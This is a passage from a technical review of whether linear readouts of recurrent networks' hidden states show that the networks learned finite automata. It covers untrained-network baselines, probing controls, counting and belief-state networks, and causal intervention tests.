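Noise may not be necessary for a network to learn transitions that hold on long strings. In the parity experiment of van Rossem and Saxe, hidden states with the same future answers merged during training, and the theory that explains these mergers includes neither noise nor regularisation. The network's error dropped suddenly and at the same time for all the lengths tested, reaching zero on both the short training strings and strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

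The transition condition explains why the network improved on the different string lengths at the same time. While every string has its own hidden state, each additional symbol produces a new hidden state, and training on short strings does not determine how the network behaves from there. Once enough hidden states have merged, every symbol leads from one existing state to another, so the network's behaviour is fixed for strings of any length.

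In practice, van Rossem and Saxe count two hidden states as merged when the distance between them is below a small threshold. The remaining difference could grow with each step if the network expanded distances, as in the unstable examples above. The network succeeded on strings a thousand times longer than the training strings, which is good evidence that this did not happen, although they did not test it directly by disturbing the hidden states.

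They also argue that the learned automaton must be correct if the training data include all strings no longer than the number of states in the task automaton, which is two for parity. This is too short in general, because an automaton with more states could track parity for two symbols and then give wrong answers. A learned automaton with m states must be correct if it agrees with the two-state parity automaton on all strings of up to m symbols.

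Pairs of hidden states with the same future answers often move apart before they merge. In the theoretical model, this happens when the two states have different learning speeds. Consistent with this, pairs in the trained network moved apart more often before merging when their learning speeds differed more.

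## Separable states in untrained networks

A recurrent network with random weights can separate an automaton's states even before training. If the weights are small, the network's hidden state depends mostly on the last few symbols, which in many automata are enough to determine the state. A linear readout may therefore succeed on a trained network even if training had little to do with it. Some of the 91% that Muškardin and colleagues reported could be such cases.

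### Clusters before training

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, raised this objection to the match Cleeremans and colleagues had found between clusters and the Reber grammar. Kolen drew the weights of a network with two hidden units from a normal distribution and, without training it, fed it every Reber string of up to eight letters. The hidden states still formed tight groups, and the strings in each group shared their last two letters.

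In this grammar, the last two letters determine the state. For example, an S after a T or another S leads to one state, and an S after an X leads to another. Each group therefore contains only one automaton state, even though the network has learned nothing about the grammar.

Kolen's explanation is that each letter applies a contracting map, which moves any two hidden states closer together. The logistic function in Kolen's units has a slope of at most ¼, and with the weights listed in the paper, each step shrinks every distance to less than 28% of its previous value. Two strings with the same last two letters go through the same two maps at the end, so their hidden states end up at most 0.11 apart in the unit square, whatever came before. Different last letters send the hidden states to different parts of the square, and the groups stay separate as long as these parts do not overlap.

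Kolen found similar groups in a random second-order network and concluded that the clusters widely credited to training do not depend on it. This explains only part of what Cleeremans and colleagues found in their trained network. One state of the Reber grammar can follow a P, a T or an X. These letters lead to separate groups in Kolen's random network, but the groups in the trained network matched the grammar states regardless of the last letter. Contraction can explain why a small group contains a single grammar state, but not why groups with different last letters were joined in the trained network.

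Kolen also noticed that the hidden states for Reber strings covered much the same area as those for random sequences of the same letters, so hyperplanes would have difficulty separating grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The last two letters determine the automaton's state only if the string has obeyed the grammar so far. To reject every ungrammatical string, the automaton needs another state that permanently records an earlier mistake, but contraction in the network gradually removes the trace of that mistake.

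### Counting the pieces in the simplest case

A random network's clusters can always be labelled correctly if one label may cover any number of them, as Kolen pointed out. The number of regions this takes depends on the automaton. In the simplest contracting network, the hidden state is a single number h that starts at 0. On reading a bit x, which is 0 or 1, the network computes

h′ = (h + x)/2.

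After the bits x₁, …, xₙ, this gives

h = xₙ/2 + xₙ₋₁/4 + … + x₁/2^n,

so the binary digits of h spell out the history with the newest bit first. After 110, for example, h is 0.011 in binary, or 3/8. The eight strings of length 3 give eight different values:

| h | 0 | 1/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String read | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
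| Last bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | even | odd | odd | even | odd | even | even | odd |

A single threshold at ½ identifies the last bit for strings of any length. Identifying parity requires a threshold between every two neighbouring values of h that have different parities, and the table has five such pairs.

For strings of length n, the values of h are k/2^n, with k running from 0 to 2^n − 1, and the string has as many 1s as the binary form of k. Suppose k ends in exactly j 1s, with a 0 before them. Adding 1 to k turns the j 1s into 0s and the 0 into a 1, so the number of 1s changes by 1 − j. The parity therefore changes exactly when j is even. There are 2^(n−1−j) such values of k, because the other n − 1 − j digits are free. Adding these up for j = 0, 2, 4 and so on gives the number of thresholds:

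2^(n−1) + 2^(n−3) + 2^(n−5) + …

The last term is 1 if n is odd and 2 if n is even. The sum is 2^(n+1)/3 rounded down, which is 5 for n = 3 and 682 for n = 10.

The 682 thresholds for parity divide the 1,024 points into 683 intervals, averaging 1.5 points each. Random labels would need fewer thresholds, about 512 on average, because neighbouring points would have different labels half the time. "Last bit" and parity are both two-state automata, and in this network the states of both are piecewise linearly separable in the general sense. Only the number of pieces shows that the network makes "last bit" trivial to separate and parity harder to separate than random labels.

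Adding more of these linear units would not help a linear readout compute parity. Each unit would hold a weighted sum of the bits, and no threshold on a weighted sum of two bits gives their parity (XOR).

### Useful predictions without training

An untrained recurrent network can appear to have learned something because its hidden states can cluster by recent symbols, which are good predictors in many sequences. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková consider networks in which each symbol's map from one hidden state to the next shrinks distances between states to at most C times their previous value, with C below 1. If such a network has N logistic units, two histories that share their last r symbols lead to hidden states at most C^r·√N apart. Clusters of hidden states therefore act like the contexts of a Markov model, which predicts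 the next symbol from the last few. Christiansen and Chater had earlier called such structure before training the "architectural bias" of recurrent networks, but had not explained it.

Tiňo and colleagues measured how useful the clusters were for predicting the next symbol. They grouped the hidden states of an Elman network with 16 hidden units into up to 300 clusters using k-means, then counted how often each symbol followed the states in each cluster. They used these counts in place of the network's output layer, both before and after training on two sequences over four symbols. For comparison, they fitted variable-length Markov models, which use longer contexts only where these improve the predictions. The error in the table below is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for uniform guessing.

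| Sequence | Best Markov model | Clusters, untrained network | Clusters, trained network | Trained network's own output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chaotic laser | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Nested strings | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

On the laser sequence, the untrained network's clusters already predicted better than the Markov model, and training added little. In the nested strings, each 1 is matched by a later 3 and each 2 by a later 4, like two kinds of brackets, so no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to predict the next one. The lowest possible error on these strings was 0.477, and training removed about four fifths of the difference between the untrained network's error and that minimum. Tiňo and colleagues recommend judging how much a network has learned by comparing it with both the Markov model and the clusters before training.

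Echo state networks rely on this bias. Their recurrent weights stay random, and training sets only the output weights, usually by linear regression. Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, extracted automata from two such networks trained to predict the next word in a small artificial language. Each network had 100 recurrent units, and the two had identical recurrent weights but different input weights. In one, the input weights came from counts of which words occurred next to each other, so similar words had similar weights. In the other, the researchers scrambled these weights at random.

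The extraction method keeps splitting the space of hidden states until the current region and the next word always determine the next region, and it merges regions that behave alike. The automaton extracted from the first network had six states and made no grammatical errors on 5,400 sentences. The scrambled network sometimes predicted a noun straight after another noun, and its automaton had 190 states.

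A network with untrained recurrent weights can therefore yield a small, correct automaton. But all 5,400 sentences had the same pattern (noun, verb, noun, "that", noun, verb, end marker), so the last three words always determine the state of the six-state automaton. The scrambled network still failed, which shows that random recurrent weights were not enough even for this task.

### Automata that need a long memory

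Contraction helps little when an automaton has to remember something indefinitely. Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues proved this in *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) for the language of strings with one a followed by any number of b's. A network for this language must accept such a string and reject an equally long string of only b's. But after the first symbol, each b applies the same contracting map to both hidden states and pulls them towards the same fixed point. Any continuous output function must eventually give nearly equal outputs for the two strings, so one of the answers is wrong. The same argument works for parity, using a 1 followed by many 0s and a string of only 0s, and therefore for Tomita 5.

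The theorem rules out a readout with a fixed margin, but not one with unlimited precision. In the halving network, h is positive exactly when the string contains a 1, so the test "h > 0" detects a 1 no matter how many symbols follow it. But after a 1 and nine 0s, h is 1/1,024, and every further 0 halves it.

The theorem also requires strings of unlimited length, whereas Muškardin and colleagues used strings of up to 15 symbols in their experiments. If each step preserves 90% of a difference, 23% remains after 14 steps, which may be enough for a wide random network to separate the states. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) reports that in a feed-forward network with random initial weights of +1 and −1, the hidden layer makes the parity of its inputs linearly separable with high probability. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), with 1,024 hidden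 units, a linear readout recovered the underlying variables from a random network as well as from a trained one.

Some random recurrent networks even make parity easy to read from the hidden state at every input length. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks where each symbol multiplies every hidden unit by a random number. If a unit's number is negative for 1 and positive for 0, the unit changes sign at every 1, so its sign gives the parity. The paper gives the chance that at least one of H units is suitable as 1 − 2^(−H). This figure also counts units that change sign at every 0 instead, which reveal the parity of the 1s only if the string's length is known. Without them, the chance is 1 − (¾)^H, which is still 94% for ten units.

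In such a network, the four states of Tomita 5 are even easier to separate. The sign of a unit can track the parity of the number of 0s, the number of 1s or the length, and any two of these parities determine the state. Two units that track different parities therefore place the four states in the four quadrants of a plane, where a linear readout can identify them. Ten random units have a 99.7% chance of including such a pair. The second-order networks of Giles's group also multiply hidden units by inputs, so their success on this language may be partly due to their architecture.

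Parity does not seem to become linearly separable as easily in GRUs, since a linear readout stayed close to chance on the agents Allchin trained with A2C. These agents were trained, so they are an imperfect substitute for untrained networks. Allchin contrasts parity with the last-bit automaton, where each symbol leads to the same state whatever came before it, so a network can safely forget earlier input.

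Training may teach a network only part of the state. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a transformer to track the running product of permutations from a 12-element group, which is equivalent to tracking the state of a 12-state automaton. The states fall into three classes of four, and the class can be determined by counting the inputs, regardless of their order. Late in the sequence, the transformer identified the class with 99.96% accuracy but the exact state with only 24.98%, as expected from guessing within the class. Linear readouts of its hidden states also recovered the class but were near chance at identifying the state within it.

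### Controls for architecture and for the readout

The most direct control is an untrained network of the same shape, given the same inputs. If a linear readout does equally well on both networks, its success is not evidence of learning. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied this test to a graph transformer, using linear readouts of chemical properties on 32,054 molecules. The scores for the trained and untrained networks differed by at most 0.036 on every property. For drug-likeness, they were 0.586 and 0.581, respectively.

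Shuffled labels test the readout. If it can predict randomly shuffled labels on new hidden states, the test is flawed, and if it can fit them on the original sample, the readout is too flexible. But shuffling cannot detect separability that comes from the architecture. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), classifiers recovered low-order remainders of integers perfectly from an untrained encoder, while classifiers trained on random labels scored at chance. The integers were written in base 8, where the last digit alone determines the remainder after division by 2, 4 or 8, and classifiers using the raw digits also scored perfectly. The paper therefore recommends a baseline that uses only the input. For a recurrent network, this could be a readout that uses the last few symbols and no hidden state.

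Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more structured kind of random label. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a readout has to identify each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. A readout can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. They tested hidden states from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and from an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors:

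| Hidden states | Readout | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear readout was as accurate as the linear one, but it could also memorise almost any tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and left its accuracy at 97.2%. The last two rows have nearly equal accuracy on the real task, but the readout could identify individual words more easily in the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo's second layer provides something beyond word identity.

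*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states actually encode the property. But the encoding need not come from training, since the untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6.

Control tasks also have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same control tag, so the best model for the control task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored lowest on selectivity, while its other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states cannot encode a random labelling. This assumption fails in a contracting network, because hidden states that identify the last two symbols also determine every function of those symbols, including a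 random one.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by shuffling the real labels only among hidden states at the same position. Its readouts predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will produce a correct answer when patched into another run. The shuffle is restricted this way because earlier positions succeed more often, so a readout could do well just by detecting the position. All 50 readouts did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

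For automata, one could test a readout by shuffling the state labels among hidden states whose strings end in the same two symbols. In the Reber grammar, those hidden states already share a label, so the shuffle would change nothing, and the readout's success would show only that the network retains the last two symbols. For parity, the shuffle would scramble the labels, so a readout that did better with the real labels would have to be using earlier input. An untrained network would still be needed as a second control, because random multiplicative networks pass this test for parity.

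Such controls matter most for the random automata that supplied most of the languages Muškardin and colleagues studied. In a random transition table for five states and two symbols, both symbols permute the states only about 0.15% of the time. In nearly all other cases some histories merge, so recent symbols give at least some information about the state. Ambiguity fell during training, which suggests that the architecture did not produce all of the separability, but how much it contributed is unknown.

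## Separable states in networks that are not finite-state

A network can learn separable regions during training and still not be a finite-state machine. In a finite-state machine, all the hidden states in a region must produce the same outputs when given the same later inputs, and a readout fitted to a sample of states doesn't test this. Networks with chaotic dynamics, networks that count and networks that track probabilities can all have separable regions in which different states produce different outputs for the same later inputs.

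### Chaotic dynamics

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen described a network of three tanh units that receives no input. Its output is A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise, so a plane perfectly separates the states that output A from those that output B. Kolen started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, all with output A. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the plane. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole attractor.

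Points in the ball therefore have different futures, so no region containing the ball can be a discrete state. Points in a smaller ball would also separate, only later, because the distance between nearby points grows exponentially.

One of Kolen's simpler examples shows why a finer division doesn't help. A number between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and drops its whole part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. If the line from 0 to 1 is split into thirds A, B and C, doubling stretches A over A and B, B over C and A, and C over B and C, so every region has two possible successors. In any division into a finite number of intervals, at least two, the image of the widest interval is twice as wide as the interval itself, or covers the whole line if the interval is wider than ½, so it cannot fit inside one interval. An extraction program would therefore produce a nondeterministic automaton even though the system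 is deterministic.

But chaos matters only if it affects the output. If we added a chaotic unit to a network for Tomita 5 and gave it no influence on the other units, nearby hidden states would move apart, but the four discrete states would follow the same transitions as before. The problem also disappears if the network tolerates noise. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) point out that, by Casey's theory, the extraction method of Giles's group will find any automaton that a network robustly implements, given a fine enough resolution.

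### The observers' paradox

Kolen's other argument concerns the choice of regions. A point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer records at regular intervals which region it is in. If the two regions are the right and left halves of the circle, the record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's. For example, if the point moves 50° between observations, each run has three or four symbols.

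Over all possible speeds, the pairs of runs form the language of strings rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ. No finite automaton can recognise this language, but an automaton with a stack for memory can, which makes it context-free. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, each string has three runs whose lengths differ by at most one, and the language is context-sensitive but not context-free. Intuitively, a machine with one stack uses up its count of the first run when it checks the second, so it has nothing left to compare with the third.

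The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that "the researcher's bias" determines whether a dynamical system is equivalent to a finite automaton. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993), Kolen and Pollack relate this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's proof that any open physical system can be interpreted, after the fact, as an arbitrary finite automaton. They add that the method of observation can change the class of language as well as the number of states.

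I think — to put it in terms of the example — the rotating point proves less about trained networks than this suggests.

The non-regular languages come from a collection of points with different speeds. The point that moves 50° between observations returns to its starting position after 36 observations, so a cycle of 36 states describes it exactly under either division. Kolen and Pollack address this with a single system whose speed varies chaotically. But neither system has a task, whereas a network trained on a language has fixed inputs and a fixed output. Myhill–Nerode equivalence then determines which of the network's hidden states count as the same, even if a researcher draws the regions badly.

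Kolen also makes an exception for engineering. If the aim is to obtain an automaton and then discard the network, as it was for Giles, Miller and colleagues in 1991, the network's dynamics may not matter.

### Networks that count

No finite automaton recognises the set of strings aⁿbⁿ (n a's followed by n b's), but a single number h can store the count. It starts at 1, halves at every a and doubles at every b, so it equals 2⁻ⁿ after the n a's and returns to 1 after the n b's.

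Any bounded set of counts is separable. Ten thresholds give each count from 0 to 10 its own interval, so a linear readout makes no errors on them. But the margin shrinks quickly as the count grows. The values for counts 9 and 10 are about 0.001 apart, and those for 19 and 20 are about 0.000001 apart.

The regions also stop matching the automaton's transitions at the edge of the sample. A readout fitted to counts 0 to 10 assigns h = 2⁻¹¹, the state for a count of 11, to the region for 10. If the network then reads a b, h correctly becomes 2⁻¹⁰, which is still in that region, but the automaton moves from 10 to 9. Noise can also make the network's own count wrong, because every b doubles any error in h. An error of 0.001 after ten a's grows to about 1 after ten b's.

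In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe Elman networks that learned to count in a similar way. The networks had two recurrent units and learned to predict the next symbol in a series of aⁿbⁿ strings. In one of them, each a multiplied the distance to an attracting fixed point by about 0.775, and each b multiplied the distance from a repelling fixed point by about 1.36. The product of the two rates is 1.05, so each b almost exactly undid one a.

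Many networks trained on n = 1 to 11 also predicted the strings for 12 and 13 correctly, and one continued to 18. If the networks had built a separate state for each count in the training data, they would have had no states for the longer strings. A training method that kept random weight changes only when they improved the predictions produced a network that worked up to n = 49. An automaton with 100 states could describe this network's correct predictions, but Wiles and colleagues argue that matching rates of contraction and expansion describe the network more simply and explain why it generalised.

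A network whose states are separated by a wide margin can still be counting. An LSTM can add 1 to a coordinate of its cell state for each a and subtract 1 for each b, which keeps consecutive counts equally far apart however high they go. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained an LSTM and a GRU with ten units each on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256. The GRU, whose values must stay between −1 and 1, accepted strings with one b too many as soon as n exceeded 38.

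How easily a readout can separate counts also depends on which vector it is applied to. An LSTM's hidden vector passes the cell state through tanh, and *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* reports that the hidden vector saturates before the count is finished. Since tanh 5 and tanh 6 differ by only 0.00008, counts that are easy to read from the cell state can be nearly indistinguishable in the hidden vector.

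### Testing whether a network's language is regular

Blair and Pollack devised a test that doesn't depend on the regions a researcher chooses. They trained second-order networks with two state units on Tomita's small sets of examples, then replaced the plane of hidden states with a lattice of points. The test starts with two regions, accept and reject. It splits a region whenever the same symbol sends points in that region to different regions, and stops when every region has a single successor for each symbol.

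The procedure always ends with a finite automaton because the lattice is finite, so Blair and Pollack ran it at two resolutions. If the network's language is regular, the number of states should stabilize as the lattice gets finer, and otherwise it should keep growing.

| Training set | States, 200 × 200 lattice | States, 500 × 500 lattice | States in Tomita's automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
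| Tomita 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| Tomita 4, 200 epochs | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| Tomita 4, 400 epochs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Tomita 6, 200 epochs | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| Tomita 6, 600 epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tomita 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Every network in the table classified all its training strings correctly, and a straight line separated its accepting hidden states from its rejecting ones. But the networks for Tomita 2, 3 and 7 still appeared non-regular after 10,000 epochs. The network for Tomita 4 became regular between epochs 371 and 372, when its weights moved a total distance of only 0.004. On the finer lattice, its automaton shrank from as many as 2,564 states to four.

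The Tomita 5 network had no visible clusters, but it seems to have been finite-state. It had seven states, while Tomita 5 needs only four. Because the procedure merges states with the same future, the extra states suggest that the network had learned a different regular language that fits the same examples.

Blair and Pollack call the results strong empirical evidence, not proof, and don't claim the method is efficient in higher dimensions. They also suggest that more comprehensive training sets might prevent non-regular solutions. Muškardin and colleagues used much larger training sets, which may have had this effect, but nobody has applied the test to their networks.

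### Graded beliefs

In some tasks, the best predictor has to track probabilities rather than a discrete state. A standard example is Mess3, a random process with three latent (unobserved) states and three symbols. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state (A for 1, B for 2, C for 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075.

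The best predictor keeps a belief η, a list of the probabilities of the three latent states given the symbols so far. When it sees a symbol x, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits x. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Each belief is a point in a triangle, called the belief simplex, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Mess3 can produce infinitely many beliefs, which form a fractal pattern in the triangle.

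In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They fitted a linear regression from its final 64-dimensional activation vector to the correct belief. The regression reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The error was similar when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

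Now suppose a researcher expects discrete states and takes only the highest of the three probabilities. This is a linear readout, and it divides the triangle into three convex regions that meet at the centre. If the regression were exact, the readout would identify the most probable latent state without error. But it would treat the histories AB and BB as the same state:

| Symbols so far | Belief in states 1, 2 and 3 | Most probable state | Chance that the next symbol is A | Most probable state if it is A |
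| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 2 | 35% | 1 |
| BB | 0.013, 0.975, 0.013 | 2 | 12% | 2 |

Both histories lead to the same region, but the network makes different predictions after them, and the same next symbol takes it to different regions. No transition rule for a three-state automaton can fit both histories. The readout discards the degree of belief, which the network needs for its next prediction and update.

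Distances between beliefs are also meaningful, unlike distances between the named states of an automaton. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that contexts with nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions about the future.

Shai and colleagues also used a random process that doesn't need graded beliefs. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR. An observer of this process can have only 36 different beliefs, so a finite automaton can track them exactly. The transformer represented these beliefs linearly too, but only across all its layers combined. A good linear fit to beliefs can therefore occur whether or not a finite automaton can track them exactly.

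Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same belief geometry in Elman networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers, while untrained networks gave poor fits. They also trained networks on processes that no model with finitely many latent states can generate. For one of these processes, the beliefs lie in a disc instead of a triangle. Pairwise similarities between beliefs read from the networks matched the disc with R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for a finite approximation based on the last three symbols. This counts against that approximation, but a larger finite one might fit better.

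The evidence from large language models is more tentative. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for simplex-shaped groups of features and found 13 candidates. Features can form a simplex even if position within it predicts nothing, so Levinson tested whether position predicted more than any single feature did. Position had a highly significant advantage near the corners in three candidates and in the interior in four. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that when Llama 3.2 was given sequences of numbers drawn from normal distributions, its activations encoded its estimate of the distribution on a curved surface, which a linear description may not capture well.

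None of these fits proves that a network uses the belief it contains. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found that changing the Mess3 transformer along the best-fitting directions barely affected its output.

### Finite precision

One can object that all these networks run on hardware with finite precision, so they have finitely many possible hidden states and a finite automaton can in principle describe each network exactly. Riechers and colleagues say that networks represent their processes only up to machine precision.

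The objection is correct, but the automaton it implies is far larger than the one a readout suggests. Wiles and colleagues note that a computer with four gigabytes of memory is also a finite automaton, but it has 2^(2³⁵) states, so describing it that way is useless. We understand it better as a general-purpose computer that sometimes runs out of memory.

They also borrow an example from the computer scientist Walter Savitch. The set of all strings with an odd number of a's and at most 10¹⁰ symbols is finite, but an exact automaton needs an enormous number of states to enforce the length limit. If we ignore the limit, two states are enough, and this simpler automaton describes an infinite language. By the same reasoning, a network that counts to 49 is better described as a counter with limited precision.

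Blair and Pollack's test measures this by counting a network's states at two lattice resolutions. On a 500 × 500 lattice, every network is a finite automaton with at most 250,000 states. The Tomita 4 network had four states at both resolutions once it became regular, so its automaton describes the network rather than the lattice. The Tomita 3 network went from 272 states to 808, so neither number is a property of the network. For Mess3, dividing each side of the belief triangle into 100 parts gives 10,000 small cells, and a finer division gives more, so there is no reason to single out three states.

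Weiss and colleagues argue that with finite precision, GRUs and Elman networks with tanh units are finite-state in practice, while LSTMs and Elman networks with ReLU units can count. Casey's corrected theorem likewise limits networks with noisy hidden states to finite-state computation. But a finite automaton can be a worse description than a counter, even of a network whose counting eventually fails. An automaton that accepts aⁿbⁿ up to n = 256, as the LSTM did, needs 514 states and doesn't predict the network's behavior at larger n. There, the LSTM rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with one extra b. Weiss and colleagues explain this as a counter with slightly unequal steps, such as 0.99 up and 0.98 down.

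## Whether the network uses the states that can be read out

To conclude that a network represents an automaton's states because a readout can separate them, we need three premises. First, the hidden states must be separable by the automaton's labels. Second, the separation must not be an artefact of a flexible readout, the architecture or the choice of inputs. Third, the network must use what the readout detects, meaning that its later behaviour depends on it. Accuracy figures and control experiments can establish the first two premises. The third is a causal claim, so testing it requires changing the hidden state and observing what the network does next.

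In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take similar conditions from the philosophy of representation. Part of a system represents a property if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the part can get the property wrong. A recurrent network can meet the last condition. If the hidden state of a network for Tomita 5 drifts into the region for OE after a string that belongs in EE, and the network then answers as the automaton would from OE, it has misrepresented the string.

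A correct recurrent network's behaviour must depend on some difference between the hidden states for different automaton states, but a readout may rely on a different one. Suppose a network tracks parity using only one coordinate, which is +1 or −1, and a second coordinate copies the first at a hundredth of the size but has no outgoing connections. A readout can identify the parity perfectly from the copy, although the network would give the same answers without it.

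### Moving a hidden state across a boundary

To test directly whether the network uses the states, we can move its hidden state into the region for another automaton state partway through a string. If it does use them, its outputs should then follow the automaton from the new state. For example, a network for Tomita 5 should be in OE after reading 0, where it rejects but would accept after another 0. If we move its hidden state into the region for EE, it should accept immediately and reject after one more symbol, whether 0 or 1.

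When we move a hidden state across a readout's boundary to test whether the network uses the states, the result depends on exactly where we put it. For example, the one-bit memory h′ = tanh(2h) keeps its hidden state near +0.96 or −0.96. Any boundary between these values separates the two states perfectly, so a readout might place it at 0.5. If we then move the hidden state from 0.96 to 0.4, the readout switches to the other state. But the network's own boundary is at zero, so the hidden state returns to near 0.96 within a few steps. The test fails even though the network depends entirely on this coordinate.

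Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, warn of this mismatch between a readout's boundary and the network's own. They avoid readouts and move the hidden state in the direction that most raises the score of the wanted next word relative to the current one. To move between OE and EO in an automaton, the method would have to be extended to use the network's score after a further symbol, because both states reject and the present output therefore gives no direction from one to the other.

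They judge an intervention by its completeness (whether the intended property changes) and its selectivity (whether unrelated properties stay the same). Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure. In Tomita 5, an intervention on the parity of the 0s should leave the parity of the 1s unchanged.

### Swapping part of a hidden state

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies part of the source run's hidden state into the base run, and lets the base run continue. This avoids artificial values, since the network itself produces every value that is copied. Because the swaps cover only those values, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats success under them as a weaker condition than success under arbitrary changes.

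In a recurrent network, the swap is informative only if part of the base's hidden state stays in place. If the whole hidden state were copied, the network would have the same hidden state as after the source string, so its later outputs would be the same as after that string, whether or not it uses the states that can be read out.

Suppose the base string is 0 and the source string is 1, and we copy only the part that is supposed to store the parity of the 0s. The source has an even number of 0s and the base has an even number of 1s, so the result should be EE and the network should accept. The network rejects both original strings, so this answer could not have come from either run alone.

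The relevant part is rarely a set of whole units, because trained networks tend to spread information over many of them. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) therefore learns a rotation of the hidden state and swaps coordinates in the rotated space. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the swap as

h_new = Q⁻¹((I − D)Q h_base + D Q h_source).

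Q is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each coordinate to keep. Gradient descent adjusts Q to make the network's outputs after a swap match the hypothesised algorithm's outputs after the same swap. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the two outputs match. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the match between network and algorithm on the pairs tested but does not establish that the match is exact.

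Grant and colleagues trained GRUs, LSTMs and transformers to read between 1 and 20 symbols and then produce the same number of response symbols. Using DAS, they found that the recurrent networks kept a single count, which rose as they read symbols and fell as they produced them. However, the count showed signs of varying continuously instead of taking sharply distinct values. In some versions of the task, the networks matched the counting algorithm only approximately or failed to match it. A swap can therefore show that a network uses a quantity without showing that the quantity is discrete.

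### An accurate readout that points the wrong way

In the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3, a readout of the belief can be accurate without following the directions the network uses. Emneby and colleagues compared three ways of finding the directions that represent the belief. Ordinary least squares (OLS) gives the linear readout with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty to that error, λ times the sum of the squared weights. DAS selects directions by whether swapping activations along them has the right effect on the output, not by readout error.

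To test the OLS and ridge readouts, the researchers made the smallest change to the network's activation vector that would make the readout give a new belief. They then compared the network's prediction with the correct prediction for that belief.

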